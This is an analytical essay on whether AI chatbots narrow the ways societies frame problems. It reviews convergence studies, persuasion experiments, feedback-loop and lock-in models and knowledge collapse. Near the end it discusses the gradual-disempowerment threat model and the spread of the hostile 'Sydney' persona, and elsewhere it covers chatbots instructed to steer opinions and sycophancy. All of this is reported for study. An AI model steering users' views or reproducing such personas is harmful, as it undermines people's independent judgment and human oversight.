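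*A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) treats variety as capital, a stock of frames and problem formulations that a society can combine when it faces something new. A frame can therefore be worth keeping even if it has been useless for years. Before 2020, for example, people in most cities took the daily commute for granted and argued about how to transport commuters. When the pandemic emptied offices, those who had long asked whether office workers needed to travel at all had something to contribute.

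Having several ways of seeing a problem also helps a democracy correct itself. Deliberative control starts with someone noticing that the dominant frame is only one of several, which is much easier for a person who already uses another. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should pay more attention to lasting publics and the feedback loops they depend on. Bus passengers or parents at a school could form such a public and tell the council, year after year, how its road schemes affected them. If they came to describe their problems as a shortage of road capacity, the council would lose that feedback even though everyone was still free to speak.

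More variety isn't always better. Sourati and colleagues accept that it makes coordination and communication harder. A council with forty definitions of the traffic problem may never agree on what to build. Some of the variety in any population also comes from people being wrong.

### How everyone can gain while the group loses

Suppose a city's traffic jams have one main cause, which is equally likely to be any of ten. Ten residents each independently think of two possible causes, so each has a 20 percent chance of including the true one. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, which leaves about an 89 percent chance that at least one of them thinks of it.

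Then the residents all ask an AI system, which gives everyone the same list of five possible causes. Each resident now has a 50 percent chance of having the true cause on their list, much better than before. But because the lists are identical, the chance that at least one resident has it is also 50 percent.

| | Chance that a given resident has the true cause | Chance that at least one of the ten has it |
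|---|---|---|
| Each thinks of two causes alone | 20% | 89% |
| All read the same list of five | 50% | 50% |
| All read the list, and each adds one cause at random from the other five | 60% | 95% |

Each resident is better informed with the system, so none has a reason to stop using it. The loss appears only when they meet and find that nobody has anything to add. In the last row, where people treat the list as a starting point and each contribute one idea of their own, the group does better than it did without AI.

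The 89 percent figure assumes that residents come up with ideas independently. Real residents read the same local paper, so their unaided ideas would overlap and the figure would be lower. The example also assumes that the group recognises the true cause when somebody mentions it. If the residents voted for the most popular cause instead, a true cause that only one person had named would lose. If the AI system's list included the true cause more than nine times in ten, the group would do better relying on the list than on ten people thinking alone.

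Experiments on generating ideas have found a similar pattern. In studies that Sourati and colleagues review, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas in greater detail, and less experienced or less creative writers benefited most, but different people's ideas were more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), the earlier and longer version of the review, also cites work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that a group's decisions can get worse when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is the most accurate one available. In their model of hiring, employers who all use the same good ranking of applicants make the same mistakes wherever the ranking is wrong.

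### Style, ideas and values

The strongest evidence of convergence concerns how people write. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts. It tracked how much the complexity of writing varied each month among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. Variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The amount of AI-written text helped to predict later declines for stories and abstracts, but the study found no such relationship for news. The abstracts had also been growing more alike before ChatGPT.

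Other things also changed after 2022, so the researchers ran an experiment too. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. The statistically significant reductions in variation ranged from 21 to 50 percent, but a few combinations of model and instruction had no clear effect. These models are old by now, and newer ones may write with more or less variety.

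Polishing mostly preserved the meaning. In 87 percent of cases, the original and rewritten text scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure of similarity in meaning. A resident who blames the planning rules and asks a model to tidy up her letter will probably still blame them in the new version. But the measure is coarse, and might barely register a change from "the council has abandoned us" to "residents face longer journeys", which removes the moral judgment. The study also found that rewriting made software more likely to label Republican authors as Democrats, apparently because their style had changed, since their arguments hardly had.

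Evidence about perspectives and reasoning is thinner, and much of what the 2026 review cites is about models instead of people. For example, researchers asked GPT-3.5 a thousand times to answer questions from the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about morality. Its answers varied much less than people's and were closest to those typical of rich Western democracies. This shows how narrow a source can be, but it doesn't show that readers come to agree with the source.

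A few experiments come closer to testing this. The 2025 version of the review describes one in which Indian participants wrote about subjects such as their country's food with AI suggestions. Their essays became more like those of American participants and lost local details such as rituals. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* reports two experiments on simulated social media, where an AI summary of a discussion improved the quality of people's comments. It also made the comments more similar to the summary, and people engaged less with the discussion. Because people can learn from a summary what an argument is about, this is fairly good evidence that many people can take the same frame from one source. But both studies examined what people wrote with AI text in front of them, and they may not have gone on believing what they wrote.

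Convergence between countries can also reduce variety worldwide while increasing it, for a while, within each country. If Indian writers come to describe food more as Americans do, the world has fewer ways of describing it, but a reader in Mumbai may encounter one more than before.

Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tracked how long-term use of AI changes people's reasoning. The third premise therefore has good support for style and some support for the ideas people produce while using AI, but researchers have hardly tested it for the frames and values that people keep. They could do so by having a random sample of people describe problems every year and counting the frames, using the same kind of repeated descriptions that could show adoption by individuals. Gallup has asked Americans to name the country's most important problem since the 1930s, but the answers show which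 problems people consider important more than how they see them.

### The argument that convergence would be an improvement

Some writers expect AI to bring people's views closer together, and mostly welcome this. The philosopher Dan Williams argued in March 2026 that social media had shifted influence from experts to the public, and that language models would shift it back. He describes them as "a technocratising force" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Williams thinks chatbots could succeed where human experts have failed, because they can politely answer one person's particular doubts about vaccines and autism for as long as that person likes, whereas people often find experts condescending.

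Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago, according to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*. Lippmann thought the modern world was too large for citizens to understand firsthand, so he wanted expert bodies to assemble the facts for them and for policymakers. Williams concedes that experts are often wrong and that AI might reduce the variety of opinion. Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage* reports that he also considers his thesis speculative and based largely on his own use of chatbots.

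In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews similarly distinguishes technologies that make people's views of reality diverge from those that make them converge, and puts language models in the second group. Matthews notes that Claude, GPT and Gemini give similar answers to the same questions, which he attributes to their training on very similar text. Consulting several chatbots may therefore add little variety.

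American television in the 1960s showed both effects. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) recounts that about 90 percent of viewers on a given evening watched one of three networks' news programmes. The networks relied on officials and recognised experts, which helped create broad agreement on basic facts but also helped the government wage a war based on lies. The article is nonetheless fairly hopeful about AI, partly because AI developers have a commercial reason to provide accurate information.

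### What Burn-Murdoch measured

In a March 2026 *Financial Times* article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch tried to quantify the idea using survey data on Americans' political views. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies the data as the Cooperative Election Study. He found that Grok nudged conversations towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. All four moved hardliners on both sides towards more moderate positions. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

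Burn-Murdoch used language models, rather than members of the public, as the users in these conversations. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, described and criticised the method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch told half of the simulated users what to believe, based on the survey, and the simulated users then discussed politics with the chatbots. He calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80 percent) and the chatbot's answer (20 percent).

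That average produces much of the moderation by itself. Suppose one user starts at 1 on a ten-point scale, another starts at 9, and the chatbot answers both with a 5. The formula moves the first to 1.8 and the second to 8.2, so the gap shrinks from 8 points to 6.4. If the chatbot partly mirrors its users and answers 3 to the first and 7 to the second, the gap still shrinks, to 7.2. Under this formula, the two users move apart only if the chatbot's answers are further apart than the users' starting views. The calculation can show how the chatbots' answers compare with people's views, but it assumes that people will move toward those answers.

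Rosen-Birch objects to the 20 percent figure in particular. Burn-Murdoch based it on a study in *Science* in which researchers told models to persuade people, and an ordinary answer may have much less influence. Rosen-Birch also doubts that a language model changes its mind the way a person does. Both objections are strong. The complaint that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, is weaker, because Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners still moved towards the centre on average when the chatbots knew their political leanings. This answers the complaint for simulated users who state a position, but perhaps not for a real person who argues with a chatbot every evening for a year.

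The comparison with social media is also open to dispute. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) argues that social media exposes people to more viewpoints than they would otherwise see, and that newspapers and television have done more to polarise people. If that is right, social media has done less damage for AI to repair, and people who move from social media to chatbots may see fewer viewpoints.

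### Experiments with real people

The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes a survey of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13 percent of eligible voters, had used one to look up information relevant to their vote. In a set of experiments, 2,858 people rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines before and after researching two of these subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. The result held even when the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

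These people's views converged because more of them believed the same true things, which is hard to object to. The result is evidence against the fear that chatbots leave voters misinformed, at least after short sessions with a few models in one country. The Institute also mentions a worry that voters' perspectives could narrow if a single fluent answer replaces a list of sources. The experiments did not settle that, because researchers can't tell from ratings of a fixed set of claims whether people would have raised different issues themselves.

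Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested the effect on political polarisation more directly by having 811 Americans chat with GPT-4o for up to six minutes about support for Ukraine. Walter instructed one version to move people towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which stood for keeping support at its current level. In that group, the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative fell from 1.86 points to 1.58. People's views were still measurably closer to the middle a month later, although most participants never moved.

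A second experiment, on immigration with 838 people, compared the chatbot with paid human persuaders and with a page of text containing the same arguments. The differences between the three were not statistically significant, and the text persuaded people at least as much as the chatbot did. The effect therefore did not require conversation with an AI system, though people may consult a chatbot more readily than they read a leaflet.

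Walter's experiments are weak evidence for Williams's prediction, because Walter told the chatbot to make people more moderate. The control group in the Ukraine experiment may be more informative about ordinary use. People in that group talked to a chatbot told to make them feel validated and more confident in their views, much as a sycophantic one would, and the gap between liberals and conservatives didn't change. However, they talked to it for only six minutes, so this evidence is also limited.

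People who talked to the moderating chatbot also said they better understood those with very different opinions. So people's positions can become less varied even as they become more aware of the alternatives. A survey that recorded only positions would not have shown this.

Walter chose the midpoint, which was the policy at the time, because it seemed neutral, and admits that people stop agreeing on the value of depolarisation once somebody picks a specific position. If a chatbot moved everyone in a city to a view halfway between wanting a two-lane bypass and wanting a four-lane one, they would be less polarised, but it would be no clearer whether the city needed a bypass.

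### When convergence is learning and when it is loss

If thousands of people stop believing that vaccines cause autism, the variety of beliefs falls and the society is better off. The question is factual, the evidence against the claim is strong, and the experts are right. Anyone who wants to revive the claim can still look for new evidence.

Variety in how people see a problem matters much more when experts share the same mistake, as they sometimes do. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren saw the problem differently and had a laboratory in which to pursue their idea. They argued that a bacterium caused most ulcers, and the profession took about a decade to accept this. An AI system trained on the medical literature of 1980 would have accurately repeated the stress and acid explanation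 to every patient and medical student who asked.

Chatbots may also represent experts' views less well when the experts disagree. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions. The models usually leaned the same way as the panel, but they did systematically worse where the economists were divided, which is where users most need to know that there is more than one view.

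Expertise settles less about questions of value than about questions of fact. An engineer can estimate how many minutes a bypass would save and how many collisions a safer crossing would prevent, but has no special authority over how many minutes a child's safety is worth. Figures that look factual often include value judgments. An estimate of what congestion costs a city, for example, depends on somebody's decision about how much an hour is worth. Choosing a party is also partly a question of value, and the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots tend to favour certain parties when Danes ask whom to vote for. If many voters followed that advice, their agreement would not mean they had learned which party was right.

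Growing agreement on a value can be progress, as the rejection of slavery was. But people reached that agreement through a long public argument, in which abolitionists had to overcome their opponents' arguments. Agreement is less reassuring if most people have heard only one side.

For that reason, it matters a great deal whether minority frames remain available, and chatbots differ widely in this. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a *Washington Post* test of six chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only a left-leaning argument in 80 percent of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent. A population that relied on Gemini might learn the same facts as one that relied on GPT but hear more of the objections. Even so, presenting two sides does not cover every frame.

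Competition between chatbots might preserve some variety. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that new models from conservative social media sites were dividing the field, though their performance was uneven. But a chatbot's answers may not match its advertised politics. In the *Washington Post* test, the right-wing site Gab's model, advertised as built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one.

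Most chatbots will explain a minority view if asked, but that helps only people who already know the view exists. A better test of whether minority views are available is to ask a chatbot an open question, such as what is wrong with a city's traffic, and see whether the answer mentions more than one possible problem.

The same AI answer can teach people something and also narrow how they see a problem. Suppose AI systems convince nearly everyone in the city that new lanes fill up within a few years, which much of the research on road building supports. Residents would have learned something, and the council might drop a bad scheme. But if the systems, in the same answers, also judged every alternative by the minutes it would save drivers, residents could give up the bypass and still never ask whether children can cross the road.

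## How feedback could make one way of seeing hard to undo

The argument's fourth premise is that if a society came to see its problems in fewer ways, the narrowing would not wear off by itself, because people, institutions and later AI systems would all build on the narrower debate.

The loop starts when developers train a model on text that people wrote. Residents ask the model about traffic, and some come to describe the jams as a shortage of road capacity. They write letters, posts and reports in those terms, with or without the model's help. Developers collect this writing and train the next model on it. If this explanation makes up a larger share of the new text than of the old, the next model will probably give it more often.

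When developers train models mainly on the output of earlier models, rare material gradually disappears, a problem engineers call model collapse. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a related loop that starts one step earlier, in people. People who adopt an AI system's way of seeing a problem use it in their own writing, so developers could remove every machine-written page from the training text without breaking the loop.

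Whether the loop matters depends on how much of each change in one model is passed on to the next. Suppose a new model leans 10 points further towards road capacity, this shifts people's writing enough to make the next model lean another 5, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total shift levels off near 20 points. If each round passed on all of the previous change or more, the total would keep growing until it reached the end of the scale. *The social consequences of AI delegation* lists conditions that could affect the amount passed on, including how few companies supply the models, how similar the models are, how varied people's questions are, and how often people take the advice and act on it.

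### What would count as lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which a set of ideas or values is dominant and very hard to reverse. An idea can be dominant for a long time without being locked in. For example, nearly everyone accepts that the Earth orbits the Sun, but astronomers would have to reconsider if good evidence turned up against it.

One test for lock-in is whether the dominant view persists after its cause is removed. If developers changed their models' default answers about traffic, or residents stopped asking, the old range of explanations might return within a few years. That would mean AI had been sustaining the dominant view without locking it in. A second test is whether people who see the problem differently can persuade others and change what the council does. If the old range of explanations did not return for decades, and these people's efforts failed throughout that time, lock-in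 would be a fair description.

A society might also undo only part of the change. Residents might rediscover the other explanations while the council still compared schemes only by the minutes they would save drivers. They might change that method too, but only after the city had built the bypass.

### How a group can recycle its own mistakes

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model, simulations and records of real conversations to study how one way of seeing could become hard to undo.

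In the mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system estimate an unknown number, such as the percentage of the city's jams that narrow roads cause. At every step, each person gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement, perhaps from her own commute. The AI system receives everyone's estimates and how confident each person is, combines them and broadcasts the result. Each person then combines the broadcast with her own measurements.

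People mistakenly treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the system. A resident who is fairly sure that the roads are to blame hears the same view in the broadcast and becomes surer. The system then takes in her greater confidence and broadcasts it to everyone, including her.

Two numbers describe how much the parties trust each other. The system's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the system is λ₂. A trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it as a tenth of what it claims to be. If there are N participants including the AI system, confidence that leaves the system comes back multiplied by

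(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

When this product is below 1, recycled confidence shrinks on each trip, new measurements come to outweigh it, and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. When it is above 1, recycled confidence compounds. At 1.1, for example, it grows by 10 percent on each trip, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate and soon have almost no weight. Errors in the earliest measurements then stay in the estimate permanently, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never reaches the true value. At exactly 1, the group still approaches the truth but becomes overconfident.

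A hundred people and one AI system cross this threshold once each side's trust in the other exceeds 0.1. That seems low, but trust may fall as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends. The theorem also gives no estimate of how wrong the group will be. If people's errors are independent, the average of many early measurements could be close to the truth. The group's overconfidence would do more damage if traffic later changed, because the group would hardly respond to new evidence.

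However, the model may be too optimistic about frames, because it relies on new measurements to correct the group below the threshold. A commuter can measure how long she waits at a junction, but she can't measure whether waiting time is what the city should care about most. She could collect accurate figures all year without finding any sign that her view of the problem was too narrow.

In the simulations, Qiu and colleagues used written opinions instead of numbers. They had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model play members of the public, and another copy play an expert authority that secretly got its beliefs from them. The opinions came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and covered subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarised everyone's beliefs, and the simulated people then revised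 their own. On all four subjects, opinions ended up clustered near one end of the scale. In one run, the public was split into two opposing camps, with an average opinion near the middle, but after 200 rounds almost everyone was on one side.

Simple averaging would have left that group in the middle, so the simulation adds to what the equations show. But the researchers told the simulated people to consult the authority and revise their views, gave them no new evidence, and used the same model to simulate everyone. Real residents can ignore the authority, ask their neighbours or check for themselves.

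### What real chat logs show

Qiu and colleagues then studied WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a separate website over about a year. They used language models to extract millions of concepts from these conversations and arranged the concepts in a tree, with related ones on nearby branches. They counted variety as high when people's messages drew on concepts from distant branches. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

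The researchers first looked for a decline over time in the variety of these value-related concepts. Variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers suggest that people may have learned to make better use of the models' versatility. Specialised work moving from one model to the other could explain part of the difference, but not why it was so large for concepts about values. When the researchers included all concepts, variety fell among users of both models.

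Their second test used the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most outside influences change smoothly, so if variety suddenly starts to fall faster on those dates, the new version is a likely cause. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches in the data. On one of the other measures, it turned upwards at one switch, though that change fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also followed the most active 1 percent of users, comparing each person with themselves over time. All six versions of that analysis showed less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

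This is evidence that changing a model can change what many people write about, but it only weakly supports the full loop. A new version can differ from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human text. It might be better at certain tasks and attract more questions about them. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the declines occurred. They measured only the subjects people raised, so messages about traffic could look the same whether people blamed the roads or the planning rules. They also didn't test whether variety would return if the website restored the old version, which would be a more direct test of lock-in.

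The researchers propose better experiments. AI companies could randomise what their chatbots do and follow users over time, and outsiders could build a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Either experiment could end by removing the influence and waiting to see whether its effects last.

### How small edits can add up

Small biases could also accumulate as people read one another's messages, without anyone retraining an AI model. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They used Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model of opinion, in which each person keeps some attachment to her initial view and is otherwise open to what other people write.

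A simplified version shows how the accumulation works. Imagine a city where support for a bypass averages x₀ on a 100-point scale. Everyone gives weight s to other people's messages and 1 − s to her own starting view, and an AI editing tool shifts every message by b points in favour of the bypass. When opinions settle at a new average x, the messages average x + b, so

x = (1 − s)x₀ + s(x + b)

Solving for the change in the average gives

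x − x₀ = sb / (1 − s)

If s is 0.8 and b is 2 points, the average eventually moves by 0.8 × 2 / 0.2 = 8 points, four times as much as the tool changes any one message. Starting from 50, the average reaches 51.6 after one round, 52.9 after two and 53.9 after three, and keeps rising towards 58.

As s approaches 1, people keep less of their starting views, and the formula gives impossible results, such as a shift of 198 points on a 100-point scale when s is 0.99. A real editing tool would probably push less as messages got closer to the position it pushes towards. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore assume, in their mathematical analysis, that the tool pulls each message part of the way towards a fixed point. The last column of the table uses a tool that moves every message a tenth of the way towards 70, which is also a push of 2 points when opinion averages 50.

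| Weight on others' messages (s) | Shift if the tool always adds 2 points | Shift if the tool pulls a tenth of the way towards 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 13.1 |
| 0.99 | 198 (impossible) | 18.2 |

With the more realistic tool, the shift cannot exceed 20 points. As s approaches 1, the whole population ends up at the tool's position.

This amplification is reversible, so it isn't lock-in. If the city switched off the editing tool, opinion would drift back towards 50, because people in this model never entirely give up their starting views. Half of the shift would disappear in about three rounds at s = 0.8, and in about 69 rounds at s = 0.99. The shift becomes permanent only if the starting views change too, which could happen as one generation replaces another. Children who grew up when average support was 58 might take 58 as their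 starting point, and their opinion would then return to 58 rather than 50 if the tool were switched off.

To test whether AI tools introduce such biases, Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine language models social media posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested subjects. They asked the models to improve the posts, or to turn the arguments into posts, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored how strongly each text supported one side before and after the model rewrote it.

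Every model shifted texts in a consistent direction on most subjects. One of Google's Gemma models made posts more supportive on every subject except atheism, where it made them less supportive. Models from different companies had largely similar biases. The opinions models gave when asked did not reliably predict their edits. Their opinions of atheism were favourable, for example, but their edits made posts about it less favourable.

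The researchers put the measured biases of the Gemma model into a simulation of about 80,000 Twitter users, with real connections between the accounts but invented opinions. When 60 percent of users edited their posts on abortion with the model, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the average bias of a single edit, the highest ratio the researchers found. This ratio doesn't show how many points opinion moved. The simulation assumed that these users accepted every edit, but some real users would change the text back.

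The eight-week experiment with hints about basic income found no build-up in people's attitudes, but it was not designed to track what participants passed on to others. To test amplification, researchers would need to randomise whole groups of friends or colleagues, give some groups a slanted editing tool, and measure opinion across each group.

Some biases may be easy to remove. The same researchers tested the instructions behind X's "Explain this post" button, which has Grok add context to other people's posts. Across 78 posts about abortion, Grok backed up anti-abortion posts more often than posts supporting abortion rights. One of the four guidelines in its instructions was to challenge mainstream narratives. When the researchers deleted that guideline, they could no longer detect a statistically significant bias.

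### When good advice makes it less worthwhile to learn

A society could also lose the knowledge it needs to question how it sees a problem. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) examine how this might happen even when AI gives everyone excellent personal advice.

The model separates two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everybody, such as how traffic responds to a new road. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as the safest way for her child to walk to school. A good decision needs both, and in the main version of the model, context-specific knowledge is useless without the general knowledge to interpret it.

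When people make an effort to learn, they produce both knowledge for their own situation and general knowledge that others can use. A mother who spends a week watching the junctions near her home finds a safe route for her child. She may also tell a residents' meeting that drivers speed up where the road widens. But she did the work to find the route, and she gains little from adding to what the city knows.

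If an AI system tells a resident and her neighbours the safest routes, they can choose well without spending a week watching the junctions. But the world keeps changing, so the city's general knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it by watching. As that knowledge declines, learning about one's own situation becomes less useful, so people make even less effort to learn.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that what happens to general knowledge depends on how much people reduce their effort to learn when learning becomes less rewarding. If a 1 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4 percent, general knowledge settles above zero, but at a lower level the more accurate the AI is. If effort falls by more than 4 percent, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep it, but one that falls below a critical level loses it all. In this second case, once the AI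 passes a certain accuracy, a society loses all its general knowledge however much it started with.

This fits the definition of lock-in better than the opinion model does. If general knowledge has fallen far enough, people have too little of it to make learning worthwhile, so making the AI's advice worse, or even switching the AI off, won't restore it.

More accurate advice can improve welfare up to a point and reduce it beyond that. The paper therefore considers a regulator who adds noise to the advice. If general knowledge is low but still recoverable, the best such policy is to withhold AI advice completely until knowledge recovers, then permit it up to a fixed accuracy. This would be hard to defend to a patient who needs the better advice today. Pooling what people learn raises welfare in every version of the main model, without withholding or degrading anyone's advice.

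The result depends on several conditions. The model assumes that everyone chooses effort for private benefit, which leaves out scientists, reporters and local campaigners who learn in order to tell others. A response of more than 4 percent is very strong, and the paper doesn't estimate the real figure. Institutions can weaken the response by requiring a minimum amount of learning, as medical schools do. The main version of the model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already untrue in mathematics. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some of this knowledge, complete collapse no longer occurs, but better personal advice still lowers the total amount of general knowledge.

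As early evidence, they cite studies that found that after ChatGPT's release, activity fell on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects ChatGPT handles well. When a chatbot answers a question privately, nobody has to publish an answer. But these sites record only knowledge shared in public, and people may still be learning things they no longer post there.

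### Views that nobody has written down yet

New ways of seeing a problem often exist as a feeling or a habit before anyone puts them into words. In 1975, campaigners in Ithaca, New York, began to use the term "sexual harassment" for something many women had experienced at work but had no common name for. A model trained on everything published up to 1970 would have had accounts of such behaviour in its training data, but not the concept that made it a single public problem.

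Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, calls this weakness "epistemic anachronism". Models learn from the past, while citizens in a democracy keep forming and revealing views that no dataset contains yet. People know more than they can express, hide unpopular opinions until they find out that others share them, and form some views only while arguing.

Wihbey imagines a region whose newspapers have closed. An AI news service, trained on every earlier story about the region, takes over. It covers council meetings, emails people for comments and tries to quote groups that the old papers neglected. The stories are fairly reliable, if a bit dull, and residents are probably better off than with no news. But they start to discuss local affairs in the terms the service uses, and their comments become material for its next stories. After a while, it is hard to find out what residents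 would have thought without the service.

If AI systems have shaped human values, developers who try to match the systems to those values are partly matching them to the systems' own earlier output. Wihbey told Northeastern University (2024) that the result could be "a kind of lock-in" in how people understand the world.

Wihbey considers the objection that human journalists also reuse predictable frames, but thinks it misses the central question of whether machines fit democratic values. The objection seems more important than that. If a local paper had spent forty years describing traffic as a shortage of roads, an AI service that did the same would not narrow the city's debate any further. Models can also learn about new views within days by searching the web, if someone has published them. Wihbey's point is strongest for what people have not yet said in public, such as a father's decision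 to drive his children to school because one crossing frightens him.

The same thing could happen on a smaller scale between one person and one assistant. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a "trust trap", in which a person comes to trust an assistant that closely fits her preferences, so she uses it more and it influences her more. But the assistant learned those preferences from her past behaviour, so its advice keeps steering her towards what she used to prefer. A resident who drove everywhere when she set up her assistant might keep getting driving routes long after she would have liked to try the bus.

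### When AI wording becomes the standard wording

A frame can spread through institutions without anyone retraining a model. People adopt machine-generated wording, organisations keep it, and it becomes part of the language everyone encounters next. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, call this process recursive semantic normalization.

Liapis and Panagopoulos propose three signs that a common wording has become a norm: people correct those who depart from it, they expect one another to use it, and organisations write it into templates, style guides or marking schemes. For example, a planning officer might ask a chatbot to draft a consultation form that asks residents how "road capacity constraints" affect them. If other departments copy the form, and officers send back replies that don't address capacity, all three signs are present, even if nobody involved knows where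 the phrase came from.

Once residents use the phrase themselves, its origin is even harder to trace. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this "provenance laundering". A councillor who hears the same description from forty residents will reasonably treat it as forty separate judgments, though all of them may have got it from one or two models. Labels on AI-written documents don't solve this, because people keep using phrases after they have forgotten the document.

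The changes can be too small to notice from year to year. Suppose that each year, phrases from a stable stock of AI wording replace 5 percent of a council's remaining original wording, and none of the replaced wording returns. After ten years, about 40 percent of the original wording would be gone. To attribute that change to AI, researchers would also have to estimate how the council's language would have changed without it.

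The evidence for this process is strong for word choice but thin for ideas. Studies that Liapis and Panagopoulos review estimate that language models were used on at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that AI helped write about 14 percent of the text in United Nations press releases by late that year. Words typical of chatbots have also become more common in unscripted speech. The evidence on frames and arguments comes mostly from single experimental sessions. Liapis and Panagopoulos know of no evidence yet for the deepest level, which is the distinctions people draw and the conclusions they think follow.

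### Culture that no longer depends on people

Looking much further ahead, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. If AI takes over most of the work, that dependence ends, and people could permanently lose influence even if no AI system tries to seize power.

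In this account of culture, ideas, values and customs compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, like a recipe or a way to settle disputes, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, they have all depended on people to remember and repeat them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a belief could be.

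AI systems can create, select and pass on ideas themselves, which could weaken that limit. Ideas that AI systems find easy to process and reproduce would gain an advantage, whether or not they were good for people. Change could also speed up. Societies slowly learned to deal with spam and online radicalisation, but they might not have time to learn to deal with one danger before the next arrived.

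Kulveit and colleagues offer one small example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The pattern did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it. Companies now usually adjust their public chatbots to prevent it, so this loop was at least partly reversible.

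In the milder outcome the paper describes, human culture flourishes but does little to shape how society develops. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states they live in. In the extreme outcome, AI systems produce culture mainly for one another, and people cannot follow it or benefit from it. The paper also argues that losses of human influence in different areas reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on changing public opinion and the law.

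Critics have questioned several steps in this argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that AI may supply most culture but argues that people will still decide what to consume, provided they keep most of the wealth. It also argues that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were doing well. According to the notes, the convincing versions of the argument depend either on AI systems that don't serve human interests or on a small group gaining power over everyone else. The notes put the chance of all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of either of those outcomes.

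The notes also argue that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, with AI's help, and that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could give people more effective control over their situation. Both points have some merit. But people can copy those who flourish only if they can recognise flourishing, and AI may have taught them what it looks like. To respond in time, someone must also notice that something is wrong, which is difficult when a change is slow and every answer is accurate.

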